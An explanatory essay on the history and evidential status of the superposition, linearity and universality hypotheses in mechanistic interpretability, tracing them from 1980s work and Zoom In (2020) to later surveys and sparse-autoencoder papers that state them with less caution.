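# How working assumptions became foundations in neural network interpretability: superposition, linearity and universality

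## What are the three assumptions, and what would count as testing them?

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of machine learning research that tries to explain what trained neural networks compute by studying their internal parts. Developers design the training procedure, but training, not the developers, sets the millions or billions of numbers, called weights, that make up the resulting program. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes the goal as knowing enough about a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to do something practical with it, such as controlling it more precisely. It compares the work to reverse engineering an engine, where researchers break the object into parts, form hypotheses about what each part does, and test those hypotheses.

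Breaking a network into parts requires some prior idea of what the parts are. Much of that idea has come from three conjectures: that networks store more concepts than they have neurons (superposition), that concepts are directions in a space of activations (linearity), and that different networks learn the same parts (universality). All three appeared together in a 2020 essay that labelled its claims speculative. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a large survey of the field, still describes such hypotheses as "not yet rigorously proven", but adds that they have shaped the choice of methods and experiments. Sciences often work this way, and the historian Thomas Kuhn used the word "paradigm" for the shared concepts, methods and standards within which a science proceeds.

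### Neurons, features and circuits

A neuron is a unit of a network that outputs one number, its activation. In a typical layer, each neuron multiplies its incoming numbers by weights, adds them up and applies a simple nonlinear function, often the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A layer of 512 neurons turns every input into a list of 512 activations, which is a point in a 512-dimensional activation space. A direction in this space is a combination of neurons in fixed proportions. Each neuron also has its own direction, along its axis.

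Transformers, the networks behind current language models, also have a residual stream, a vector passed from layer to layer. Each layer reads from it and adds the output of an attention module, which moves information between positions in the text, and the output of a block of neurons, which works on each position separately. Inside the block of neurons, the nonlinear function acts on each axis by itself, which sets individual neurons apart from other directions. The residual stream has no comparable step. One could rotate the whole stream, adjust the surrounding weights to match, and get a network with the same behaviour, so there is little reason to expect a single coordinate of the stream to mean anything.

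A feature is a property of the input that researchers take a network to represent, for example that a text is in French. The field has no agreed definition stricter than this. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three definitions. The first counts any function of the input, which would make "cat plus car" a feature as readily as "cat". The second counts only properties that humans understand, which would exclude a chemical pattern nobody has yet noticed, even if a network that predicts protein structure relies on it. Elhage and colleagues loosely adopt the third, which counts properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, though they concede that it is slightly circular. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) instead defines features as the units of a representation that cannot be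 split into simpler independent factors. The definition affects whether a network has more features than dimensions and, as Elhage and colleagues note, whether a representation is linear.

A circuit is a set of features, and the weights connecting them, that together carry out an identifiable computation. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes one in InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. A neuron that detects cars uses features from the previous layer and responds to windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom.

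### The three claims

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that features are directions in activation space. Written out, a layer's activations *h* for an input *x* are approximately a weighted sum of fixed directions:

*h*(*x*) ≈ *ρ*₁(*x*)*w*₁ + *ρ*₂(*x*)*w*₂ + … + *ρ*ₙ(*x*)*w*ₙ

Here *w*₁ is the direction of the first feature and *ρ*₁(*x*) is how strongly that feature is present. The familiar example comes from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in a language model. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result near "queen", as if gender and royalty each had a direction. Sharkey and colleagues separate two claims in the hypothesis. The first is that several concepts together correspond to the sum of their vectors, and the second is that a more intense concept corresponds to a longer vector.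 They also distinguish a weak form of the hypothesis, in which some concepts are represented linearly, from a strong form, in which all are. Both forms concern only how the network stores a feature. Computing the feature, such as whether a text is sarcastic, may still take many nonlinear steps.

The superposition hypothesis is that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three features in a plane, their directions 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is present, with strength 1, then measuring along the three directions gives 1, −½ and −½. A ReLU sets the two negative values to zero, so all three features are read correctly from two dimensions. But if all three are present with equal strength, they cancel to zero, and the result is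 indistinguishable from no feature at all. Superposition therefore helps only when features are sparse, meaning that few are present at once. A space of *n* dimensions has only *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with *n*, so superposition can fit far more features in higher dimensions.

Universality is the claim that similar features and circuits form in different networks. The standard example is curve detectors, neurons that respond to a curved edge at a particular angle. Olah and colleagues found them in four vision networks with different designs: AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. Barez and colleagues distinguish weak universality, in which networks converge on the same algorithms but may encode them differently, from strong universality, in which the internal representations themselves converge.

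### Why the claims need separate evidence

A layer with two neurons and two features at right angles to each other is linear but has no superposition. Shi and colleagues therefore argue that two popular kinds of evidence for linearity do not establish superposition. One is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read a property off the activations. The other is steering, in which they add a direction to the activations and watch the output change. These methods can show that a concept has a direction, but not that the directions outnumber the dimensions. Superposition, as the field defines it, does presuppose that the features are linear, although it needs only the weak form of that claim. Universality is a claim about how networks compare, and two networks could both pack their features into superposition but have learned quite different features.

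The more common confusion is between superposition and polysemanticity, in which one neuron responds to several seemingly unrelated things. InceptionV1 has a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. In a small language model, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found one that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Superposition would explain such neurons, since if there are more features than neurons, some neurons have to respond to several features. But *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) points out that superposition implies polysemanticity but not the reverse. Polysemantic neurons can arise in other ways, at least three of which are easy to construct.

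The simplest case is a rotation. If two neurons each respond to a different feature, rotating the two feature directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both. The directions are still perpendicular, no information is lost, and rotating them back restores one feature per neuron.

In an example from Bricken and colleagues, a network has one neuron, which can only be on or off. Exactly one of four equally common features is present in any text, and each predicts a different next word. If the neuron switches on for feature A alone, the network can identify the next word a quarter of the time and otherwise has three equally likely options, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it switches on for either A or B, there are always two equally likely options, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the neuron with two unrelated meanings. Bricken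 and colleagues had also trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, to rule out superposition, and the neurons were still not cleanly interpretable.

The post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* gives a third construction, in which a network with four neurons learns to multiply two numbers, *x* and *y*. A natural solution uses the identity *xy* = ¼[(*x* + *y*)² − (*x* − *y*)²], so each neuron responds to a mixture of *x* and *y*. Anyone looking for an "*x* neuron" will find the network polysemantic, even though it has four neurons and only two quantities to represent.

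None of these cases shows that superposition is rare in real networks. The post's author thinks superposition probably causes a substantial part of polysemanticity, and admits to having no concrete demonstration of other causes in a real model. The author also reports that many researchers and grantmakers still treat "superposition" and "polysemanticity" as synonyms. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each cause contributes to polysemanticity in a trained model.

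### How a sparse autoencoder works

If features outnumber neurons, inspecting neurons one at a time will not find them, and most attempts to find them use a sparse autoencoder. This is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations as sums of a few directions drawn from a large dictionary. Bricken and colleagues applied it to a layer of 512 neurons, using 8 billion samples of that layer's activations. In the version they studied most closely, an encoder turns each list of 512 activations into 4,096 numbers, nearly all of them zero. Each number belongs to a dictionary entry, called a latent, which has its own direction in the original 512-dimensional space. A decoder multiplies each nonzero number by its latent's direction and adds up the results to rebuild the original activations. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to keep both the squared error of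 the rebuilt activations and a penalty proportional to the sum of the latents' values small. The penalty pushes most of those values to zero, and a heavier one gives fewer active latents and a less accurate copy. Researchers then read the texts on which a latent is active and guess what it stands for. They often treat latents as candidate features, but a latent is something the autoencoder learned, while a feature is something the original network supposedly has.

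The autoencoder's design imposes linearity and sparsity. It can only describe activations as sums of directions, and the penalty keeps few of them active at once, whether or not the network works that way. Interpretable latents are therefore weaker evidence for superposition than they seem. Barez and colleagues note that such methods can recover interpretable features even without superposition.

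### What counts as a test

A study tests an assumption if the result could have gone against it and a rival explanation predicted a different result. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that a claim about a network's insides has to be disprovable in principle, and that many current interpretations lack what this requires, such as clear criteria for success or failure. A rival is needed because several explanations can fit the same evidence equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that many incompatible circuits can explain the same behaviour, even when researchers keep only those that are faithful to the network and as small as possible.

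By this standard, finding another polysemantic neuron does not test superposition, because features that are merely rotated relative to the neurons would also produce polysemantic neurons. If the features are merely rotated, some rotation of the activation space will align each one with its own axis, whereas no such rotation exists if they are in superposition. A study could test superposition by determining whether a trained network has such a rotation, though it would first have to define what counts as a feature.

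Negative results need the same care, because a linear probe can do poorly on features that the network represents well. Shi and colleagues consider two features that share a single dimension, one pushing the activation up and the other pushing it down. If each is present 1% of the time, a decoder with a ReLU recovers about 99% of the variance of each feature. The best linear probe recovers half, however rare the features are.

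Studies also differ in what they establish about a feature. Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels. At the first, a study shows only that the activations contain the information. At an intermediate level, it recovers the feature's actual direction. At the last, it gives an account that correctly predicts what the network will do under changes the account was not fitted to. Success at one level does not guarantee success at the next. For example, a probe may read a property perfectly from activations that the rest of the network never uses.

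Those levels apply to claims about particular features. For an assumption held by a whole field, a coarser scale of five grades is enough. To see how the grades differ, suppose a household believes its balcony tomatoes wilt because they get too little water. The plants may instead be getting too much afternoon sun. Giving half of them extra water for a week, without moving any, would distinguish between the two explanations.

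| Grade | Meaning | The tomato plants |
|---|---|---|
| Tested and held | A test could have gone against the assumption and did not | The watered plants recover and the others keep wilting |
| Tested and narrowed | A test supported part of the assumption and ruled out the rest | Only the watered plants in small pots recover |
| Tested and failed | A test went against the assumption | The watered plants wilt as much as the others |
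| Supported only by methods that presuppose it | All the favourable results come from methods that take the assumption for granted | A phone app reports "thirsty" whenever it detects drooping leaves |
| Inherited without a test | People rely on the assumption because earlier people did | The previous tenant said so, and the household has watered the plants on that basis ever since |

The app could produce hundreds of readings without making the belief any safer, because leaves also droop in strong sun. The previous tenant may still have been right. A low grade describes the state of the evidence, and an assumption can be true or useful before anyone tests it. Sharkey and colleagues leave open whether superposition is "fundamentally valid or merely pragmatically useful", and they hold that even confused concepts can help research. Each grade also applies only to a particular version of a claim.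 "Some features are directions" and "all features are directions" are both called linearity, and a single experiment can support the first while refuting the second.

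## Where did the three claims come from, and how firmly were they first stated?

Olah and colleagues brought superposition, linearity and universality together in *Zoom In* in 2020, but they acknowledged that parts of their account had precedents. The oldest date from the 1980s. Some of this earlier work proposed how a network could store information, and some measured what trained networks had learned.

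### Sharing units among many concepts

The simplest way to represent a set of things in a network is to give each thing its own unit. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) described an alternative in which each thing is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit helps represent many things. It showed that this alternative can be more efficient. Suppose a fixed number of on/off units has to record the position of a dot. Each unit could cover its own small zone, or the zones could be large and overlap, so that the combination of active units gives the dot's position. This combination changes every time the dot crosses the edge of a zone, and larger zones put more edges in its path. In a space of *k* dimensions, the accuracy of *n* units with zones of radius *r* is proportional to *n* × *r*^(*k*−1), so doubling the radius in six dimensions makes the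 code 32 times more accurate.

The scheme works only if the features are sparse. When many dots crowd together, each zone contains several of them, and different arrangements switch on the same units. The superposition hypothesis also requires sparsity. But Hinton and colleagues had each unit respond to related things, such as neighbouring positions. For things with no natural position, they recommended grouping items so that membership in one group implies something about membership in others. Their scheme therefore gives no reason to expect a single neuron to respond to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

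Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, worked out the algebra of storing several things in one vector. To represent the string "aba", his method gives each letter and each position a vector. It multiplies every component of a letter's vector by every component of its position's vector, an operation called the tensor product (⊗), and adds up the results:

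*a* ⊗ *r*₁ + *b* ⊗ *r*₂ + *a* ⊗ *r*₃

Smolensky used "superposition" to mean only vector addition. If no position vector is a weighted sum of the others, the network can recover every letter exactly, but this requires at least as many dimensions as positions. Random position vectors remove that limit but introduce interference. In *N* dimensions, the expected interference between two of them is about √(2/(π(*N* − 1))). With 100 dimensions, the combined interference matches the strength of the correct letter once a string has about 13 letters, although the number of possible positions is unlimited.

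Smolensky's scheme anticipates linearity, because the stored vector is a sum, and superposition, because the possible items can outnumber the dimensions as long as few are present at once. But his aim was to answer critics who held that neural networks could not represent symbolic structures at all. He showed that they could do so in this way, and did not claim that trained networks generally do.

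Sparse coding came from the study of the brain. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field considered codes for natural images in which only a few elements are active at a time. Such a code could account for the behaviour of simple cells in the mammalian visual cortex, which respond to structure at a particular place, angle and scale. Their follow-up, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), examined codes with more elements than the input has dimensions, so the elements have to overlap. The superposition hypothesis attributes the same arrangement to artificial networks, and researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for it. The 1997 paper's subtitle, "a strategy employed by V1?", put the biological claim as a question (V1 is the primary visual cortex).

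### Directions in word vectors

The first evidence from trained networks that directions carry meaning came from word vectors. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) reports the king and queen example, which it credits to earlier work. In *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013), Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues trained vectors to predict the words surrounding a given word. They found that "Madrid" minus "Spain" plus "France" is closer to "Paris" than to any other word. On a large set of such analogies, their 300-dimensional vectors were right between 47% and 61% of the time, depending on the training method. They excluded the three words in the question when scoring, so a correct answer means only that the right word was the nearest of the remaining words.

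Mikolov and colleagues also found that adding vectors combines meanings. For example, "Russian" plus "river" is close to "Volga River". They explained that in their model, the logarithm of a word's probability depends linearly on the vectors, so adding two vectors amounts to multiplying two sets of probabilities. The words that remain likely are those that tend to appear near both "Russian" and "river". This explanation depends on the model's design, so it doesn't show whether other networks would have the same structure. But they pointed out that vectors from highly nonlinear recurrent networks also did better on analogies with more training data, and took this to suggest that nonlinear models also tend to learn linear structure.

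Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, asked what happens to a word with several meanings, such as "tie". They proposed that its vector is approximately a weighted sum of the vectors its separate senses would have had:

*v*(tie) ≈ *α*₁*v*(tie, clothing) + *α*₂*v*(tie, drawn match) + …

The weights depend on how often each sense occurs. Arora and colleagues derived this "Linearity Assertion" from a simplified model of how text is produced. To test it, they picked random pairs of words, replaced each pair with a single invented word throughout a body of text, and trained new vectors. They then checked whether the invented word's vector matched the predicted sum. With 10 pairs, the average cosine similarity was about 0.9, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way and unrelated vectors score near 0. With 30,000 pairs,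 which covered about 90% of the vocabulary, it still exceeded 0.7.

That experiment could have contradicted the assertion, and it did not assume that the dictionary of senses was sparse, but the next step did. To find the senses of real words, Arora and colleagues used sparse coding, citing Olshausen and Field. They described each word with at most five directions from a shared set of about 2,000, in a space of 300 dimensions. For "tie" the method returned directions for clothing, sports seasons, drawn matches and electrical wiring. It also mistakenly returned one for opera singers, and such mistakes were common in the last direction or two. This work contained linearity and superposition in almost their later form, and used a close relative of the sparse autoencoder, four years before *Zoom In*. But it concerned word vectors, which are fixed for each word, rather than the changing activations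 inside a deep network.

### Are some directions special?

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that individual neurons were no easier to interpret than random directions in activation space. The comparison matters because, if a network represents concepts as particular directions, those directions should be easier to interpret than random ones. They used networks trained on handwritten digits and AlexNet, which classifies photographs, and collected the images that most strongly activated each neuron or random direction. Both sets of images shared visible properties, such as a round stroke in the upper right of a digit. They concluded that meaning resides in the activation space as a whole and not in individual neurons.

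The result undermined the practice of explaining networks neuron by neuron. It was also a problem for linearity, because if almost any direction looks interpretable, an interpretable direction is poor evidence that the network uses it. However, the method relied on people looking at the few images with the highest activations, and Szegedy and colleagues conceded that it did not explain the network's behaviour on other inputs.

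*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) takes as its default hypothesis the earlier finding that random directions in activation space are as meaningful as individual neurons. It tests this against the rival hypothesis that training aligns individual neurons with meaningful concepts. The researchers applied random rotations to AlexNet's activation space and measured how well neurons and rotated directions picked out the image regions containing a labelled concept. For most concepts, the best neuron did better than the best rotated direction, so by this measure random directions are not as good as neurons. The experiment did not test whether a carefully chosen direction would do better than either.

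### Do separately trained networks match?

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) addressed universality directly in *Convergent Learning*. They trained four networks with nearly the same design as AlexNet on the same photographs, starting from different random weights. All four reached between 58.6% and 58.9% accuracy. For each neuron in one network, Li and colleagues looked for the neuron in the same layer of another network whose activations correlated most strongly with its own.

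| Convolutional layer | Neurons with no match above a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|
| First | 17% |
| Second | 37% |
| Third | 63% |
| Fourth | 92% |
| Fifth | 75% |

Some neurons had nearly perfect counterparts, but beyond the second layer most had none. Li and colleagues then checked whether several neurons together could predict one neuron in the other network. An average of 4.7 neurons did this fairly well in the first layer, and 2.5 in the second. In the deeper layers the predictions were poor even with no limit on the number of neurons. They could not tell whether the networks had learned different things there or the prediction method had failed. They concluded that networks reliably learn some features but not others, and that small groups of neurons often represent the same information in two networks without matching one to one. The experiment tested universality and supported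 only a limited version of it.

The same paper mentions neurons that respond to both wheels and faces. Li and colleagues asked whether networks learn such neurons because they are useful, or whether the neurons are just imperfect features that training happened to produce. They left the question open.

### What "Zoom In" claimed

*Zoom In* appeared in March 2020 as part of a series about circuits in Distill, an online journal. Its authors, then at OpenAI, made what they called three speculative claims:

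1. Features are the fundamental units of neural networks, and they correspond to directions.
2. Weights connect features into circuits.
3. Similar features and circuits form across models and tasks.

"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" also claims that researchers can rigorously study and understand both features and circuits. Linearity is a short statement within the first claim. Superposition is not one of the paper's three claims and comes up only as an explanation for polysemantic neurons.

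Olah and colleagues thought it was useful to state a strong version of a belief even if it might prove false, and gave the example of an early claim about cells that turned out to be wrong. They meant their own claims partly as descriptions of networks and partly as advice on how to study them. Distill introduced the series as early-stage, exploratory work, and said the claims might justify serious inquiry "if true".

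The evidence for features was most thorough for the curve detectors in InceptionV1. Images that the researchers generated to activate these neurons contained curves, and so did the photographs that activated them most. The neurons responded to artificial curves at the expected angle, but not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners. When the researchers rotated an image, one detector gradually stopped responding and the detector for the next angle started. The incoming weights could also be read as a procedure for detecting curves, and later neurons for shapes such as circles and spirals used the detectors as expected. When the researchers set weights by hand according to their understanding of the procedure, the result behaved much like the original. They did not rule out that the neurons sometimes respond, rarely or weakly, to something else.

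Olah and colleagues cited thousands of hours spent studying neurons as support for the broader claim that most neurons or other directions are understandable. They also reported that researchers were divided, and that some believed vision networks rely mainly on texture or on patterns people cannot perceive.

Their evidence for circuits came from the same network. The weights feeding a curve detector form the shape of a curve. At each point along it, earlier detectors with a similar orientation excite the neuron, and those with the opposite orientation inhibit it. A larger circuit, spanning four layers, detects left-facing and right-facing dog heads in separate pathways that inhibit each other. It then combines the pathways so that later neurons respond to heads facing either way. Olah and colleagues stressed that such accounts are falsifiable, since anyone who understands a circuit should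 be able to predict the effect of changing its weights.

"Zoom In" based its claim about superposition on a single circuit, in which one layer has a neuron for cars and the next spreads the car feature over neurons that mainly detect dogs. It suggested that the network does this to save neurons, and that it can still tell the two apart as long as cars and dogs do not appear together. The wording was tentative: polysemantic neurons "seem to result" from superposition, which "presumably" lets the network pack in more features. The paper did not estimate how many features the layer had. It treated polysemantic neurons chiefly as an obstacle, because a connection between two neurons with five meanings each stands for 25 possible connections between meanings. The possible solutions it gave were to "unfold" such networks into ones with a single meaning per neuron, or to train networks that never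 developed the problem.

Olah and colleagues were most cautious about universality. Several vision networks, including some trained on a different set of photographs, had curve detectors and neurons that respond to fine detail on one side and coarse detail on the other. They called this evidence "anecdotal" and could not say whether these simple features were the exception or the rule. They also thought that correlations between neurons were not enough evidence, since a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies would correlate without being the same feature. A proper test would identify the same features in many models and then show that the same weights connect them. Olah put the claim more strongly in an interview, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on*, saying that networks with different designs end up "literally learning the same weights".

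*Zoom In* says that it would not be completely fatal to research on circuits if universality were false, unlike the first two claims. If universality held in its strongest form, researchers could compile a "periodic table" of visual features that applied to every model. If it were mostly false, they would have to concentrate on a few socially important models and hope that those stopped changing every year. The paper does not discuss what would follow if features were meaningful but were not directions, or if polysemantic neurons had a cause other than superposition.

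### Evidence, conjecture and borrowing in 2020

The strongest evidence in *Zoom In* concerned particular neurons and small circuits in one vision network and had little bearing on superposition, linearity or universality. A curve detector is a single neuron, so showing that it detects curves does not show that features in general are directions. All seven arguments about curve detectors are consistent with networks storing many of their features in some nonlinear form.

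The essay's glossary defines a feature as any function that turns an input into a single number, then adds that features in the essay are directions. Linearity was therefore closer to a definition than a finding. The reasons for adopting it came largely from outside the essay. Two years later, Elhage and colleagues listed them: the arithmetic of word vectors, similar results in networks that generate images, interpretable neurons, the recurrence of similar neurons across networks, and the many polysemantic neurons. They wrote that, as a result, "we tend to think of" representations as made up of features that are directions, and they pointed readers to a paper disputing the word-vector result.

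*Zoom In* cites 44 works, including the word-vector paper by Mikolov and colleagues and the matching experiment by Li and colleagues. It mentions that different networks can develop highly correlated neurons, but not how many neurons Li and colleagues had failed to match. It does not cite the 1986 chapter by Hinton and colleagues, Smolensky's paper, the sparse coding papers by Olshausen and Field, the word-sense paper by Arora and colleagues, or the 2013 paper by Szegedy and colleagues. Ignorance probably doesn't explain every omission, since the acknowledgements thank both Bruno Olshausen and Christian Szegedy. But a reader who relied only on the essay would have missed the invented-word experiment, which tested linearity in word vectors, and the finding that random directions can look as meaningful as neurons.

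Superposition and universality were both conjectures, with different amounts of support. Universality was supported by an earlier experiment with mixed results and by two families of features that recurred across several networks. Superposition was supported by one circuit, a geometrical fact about nearly perpendicular directions, and a plausible reason why a network might benefit from it. In the essay, Olah and colleagues did not match their caution to the strength of the evidence. They hedged universality at length and superposition in passing, and their only caveat about linearity was the word "speculative", which they applied to all three claims.

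## How did the claims become default wording in papers, courses and research agendas?

In 2020, Olah and colleagues called their claims speculative. In *FaithfulSAE* (2025), a paper about training sparse autoencoders, Cho, Oh and colleagues wrote that research "has demonstrated" superposition in transformers. The wording had become more confident, although hardly anyone had announced a proof. The main change was in how researchers used the claims. Superposition began as a possible explanation for polysemantic neurons, then became the name of an obstacle, and finally the reason for building a tool.

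Several widely used texts from the intervening years show the change. Elhage and colleagues published their study of small artificial networks in September 2022. The following May, *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023), an informal note, described the field's long-term hopes. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from Anthropic, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. Newcomers could turn to the survey by Bereska and Gavves or to *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024). The latter includes a "beginner's roadmap" for readers such as new doctoral students. In 2025 Sharkey and colleagues set out a research agenda.

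| Date | Source | Wording | Where the hedge is | Evidence cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Elhage and colleagues | Superposition occurs in toy networks, "suggesting this may also occur in practice" | In the same sentence | Small networks trained on artificial data |
| May 2023 | Olah | "the extensive superposition of language models" | Only in a general warning that the note is speculative | None at that point |
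| May 2023 | *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* | "Many early layer neurons are in superposition" | In the closing discussion | Probes and weight statistics from seven models |
| 2024 | Bereska and Gavves | "Having defined features as directions in activation space" | In the previous section | Word vectors, probes, steering, sparse autoencoders |
| May 2024 | Templeton and colleagues | "it still isn't that tested" | The sentence is itself a caveat | Toy networks and earlier work on autoencoders |
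| 2024, later revised | Rai and colleagues | "the problem of superposition, where LM activations encode more features than their dimensions" | In a later chapter | None for the claim itself |
| January 2025 | Sharkey and colleagues | Networks "tend to use representations that exhibit strikingly linear behavior" | In the same sentence, and in a split between weak and strong forms | Probes, steering, sparse autoencoders |
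| 2025 | Cho and colleagues | "Research has demonstrated that transformer activations contain significant superposition" | None, though the section is headed "Superposition Hypothesis" | *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* |

Passages chosen for their wording can show that a hedge was dropped, but not how often. Measuring that would require taking a random sample of papers that cite, say, the toy-model study and counting how many overstate it. This small selection doesn't show a steady shift from caution to confidence, since some of the most careful wording dates from 2024 and 2025. More often, the confident phrase and the caveat appear in different parts of the same work.

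### From explanation to obstacle

Elhage and colleagues treated both linearity and superposition as claims that needed a defence. They wrote that thinking of features as directions "isn't a trivial claim", and that anyone who talks about a gender direction in word embeddings is already making strong assumptions about how networks are built. They listed four properties a representation might have, each stricter than the last: it breaks down into separate features, those features are directions, the directions don't overlap, and each direction lines up with a neuron. They expected the first two to be widespread and the last two to hold only sometimes.

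They supported linearity with observations and also argued that directions are a natural format for a network to use, because most of its computation consists of linear operations. They acknowledged that nonlinear codes are possible, but their intuition was that such codes are generally inefficient.

Researchers knew of no earlier unambiguous demonstration of superposition in a neural network, and they set out to provide one in "Toy Models of Superposition". They trained small networks to compress a list of artificial features into fewer dimensions and then rebuild the list. In one experiment, the networks had to compress 20 features into five dimensions. A purely linear network kept the five most important features and dropped the rest. A network with a ReLU at the end did the same when the features were dense, but stored extra features in overlapping directions when they were sparse. Because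 the researchers had made up the features, they knew what the network was supposed to store. Nobody has such a list for a language model, and the researchers wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

Eight months later, Olah described the immediate goal of his team at Anthropic as resolving "the challenge of superposition". He warned that everything in the note was "extremely speculative and uncertain" and asked readers to treat it like ideas shared informally by a colleague. But he was mainly warning about his hopes, such as that a complete list of a model's features might one day support claims about its safety, and he presented superposition as the problem standing in the way.

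Olah also used superposition to explain why researchers had not found certain structures. In vision models, features often form families, such as the same detector at many angles, and related neurons tend to gather in the same branch of a network. He wrote that superposition had made similar structure much harder to find in language models, and that it was probably why the branch pattern broke down in later layers. He expected the structure to be there if researchers could undo superposition. He had some evidence for this, since an earlier study had found neurons in language models that seemed to respond to a particular word in a particular language. But language models may also have much less of this structure, and researchers who explain failed searches by superposition as a matter of course no longer treat those failures as evidence for that possibility.

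*Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, published the same month, shows the same shift. It looked for superposition in real language models, and its introduction to related work calls superposition perhaps the most significant obstacle to interpreting neurons. Its list of key concepts defines polysemanticity as "a consequence of superposition", although rotated features and other arrangements can also produce polysemantic neurons. The paper therefore described superposition as an established phenomenon while still collecting evidence for it.

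The claims then took on a practical role as the rationale for sparse autoencoders. Templeton and colleagues wrote that, "if one believes these hypotheses", the natural approach is dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders. Rai and colleagues left out this condition when they introduced sparse autoencoders to beginners, describing them as a way to "tackle the problem of superposition". Cho and colleagues wrote that sparse autoencoders "address the Superposition Hypothesis", an odd phrase because it treats a hypothesis as a problem to solve rather than a claim to test.

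The meaning of "feature" also changed. Templeton and colleagues used the word both for their autoencoders' latents and for what the original network represents. They chose to train dictionaries with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries, and about 65% of the entries in the largest never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens (words and word fragments). Someone who hears of "34 million features" could easily mistake the dictionary's size for a count of the model's concepts. Templeton and colleagues avoided this mistake, writing that they had no estimate of how many features the model had and wondering if that was "even the right frame". Sharkey and colleagues prefer "latent" because "feature" has come to mean several different things.

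### What newcomers learned

Bereska and Gavves presented the field's ideas as numbered hypotheses in a chapter called "Core Concepts and Assumptions". They mentioned possible explanations for polysemantic neurons besides superposition, including rotated features and noise during training, which can spread a feature over several neurons. A common source of such noise is dropout, which randomly switches neurons off so that the network does not rely too heavily on any one of them.

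They were also careful about linearity. They called the hypothesis "a useful simplification", described evidence that some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and urged researchers to keep re-evaluating it. Yet within a page they begin the next section with "Having defined features as directions", treating the hypothesis as a definition. They make a similar jump in a box about the toy-model study, where they write that the toy model helps to explain "the superposition phenomenon observed in neural networks trained on real data". Elhage and colleagues had called that step from the toy model to real networks very unclear.

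This matters most where the survey explains how to interpret an experiment. A complex probe that finds a property in a network's activations may have computed it from simpler information. Bereska and Gavves suggested that the linear representation hypothesis resolves this difficulty. If features are directions, the failure of a linear probe suggests that the feature is absent. If a more complex probe then succeeds, the network probably contains the information needed to compute the feature but does not represent the feature itself.

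Suppose a network stores a feature in a nonlinear form. The linear probe fails, the complex probe succeeds, and a researcher who follows this reasoning concludes that the feature is not explicitly there. These results could be evidence against linearity, but the researcher has assumed linearity to interpret them. Bereska and Gavves hedged the advice, writing that linear probes could be enough "in most cases", but a student who applied it consistently would still have trouble discovering an exception.

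Rai and colleagues organised their survey around the three claims of *Zoom In*. They called features, circuits and universality "three fundamental objects of study" and gave each a branch in their beginner's roadmap. The universality branch still treats its claim as a question. Students ask whether the same features and circuits exist in different models, and Rai and colleagues pointed out that the answer may be a matter of degree. The features branch takes its claim as given. Students choose a feature and check whether the model encodes it, or they try to list all the features that an activation encodes. The main tool for listing them is a sparse autoencoder, which assumes that features are directions.

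The survey does discuss the doubts. It calls superposition a hypothesis in the chapter on findings, reports that most studies in the field "rely on" linearity, and describes results that contradict it. Rai and colleagues concluded that further research was crucial "to either validate or refute" the linear representation hypothesis, because so much of the analysis of features is based on it. But this discussion comes after the roadmap and the chapter on methods, which states superposition as a fact. A beginner who reads in order therefore learns how to use the tool before finding out that its basis is disputed.

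### Following one citation back to its source

Cho and colleagues wrote that research had demonstrated "significant superposition" in transformer activations, and they took this to suggest that models encode information as "linear combinations of sparse, independent features". They cited a single study for the first claim, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*.

That study used probes limited to a few neurons at a time on seven models, all from the Pythia family and trained on the same data. In early layers, it found neurons that responded to two-word phrases such as "social security" but also to many unrelated phrases, and it showed that a few such neurons together could pick out one phrase. In the middle layers, it found neurons that seemed dedicated to a single feature, such as French text. Statistics on the models' weights also suggested that superposition was concentrated in the first quarter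 of the layers.

The later sentence omits most of this detail. "Transformer activations" covers every layer, whereas the study contrasted early layers with middle ones. The phrase also covers the residual stream, but the study examined neuron outputs and noted that superposition takes a different form in the residual stream. The later sentence also leaves out the apparently dedicated neurons, which were half of the main finding.

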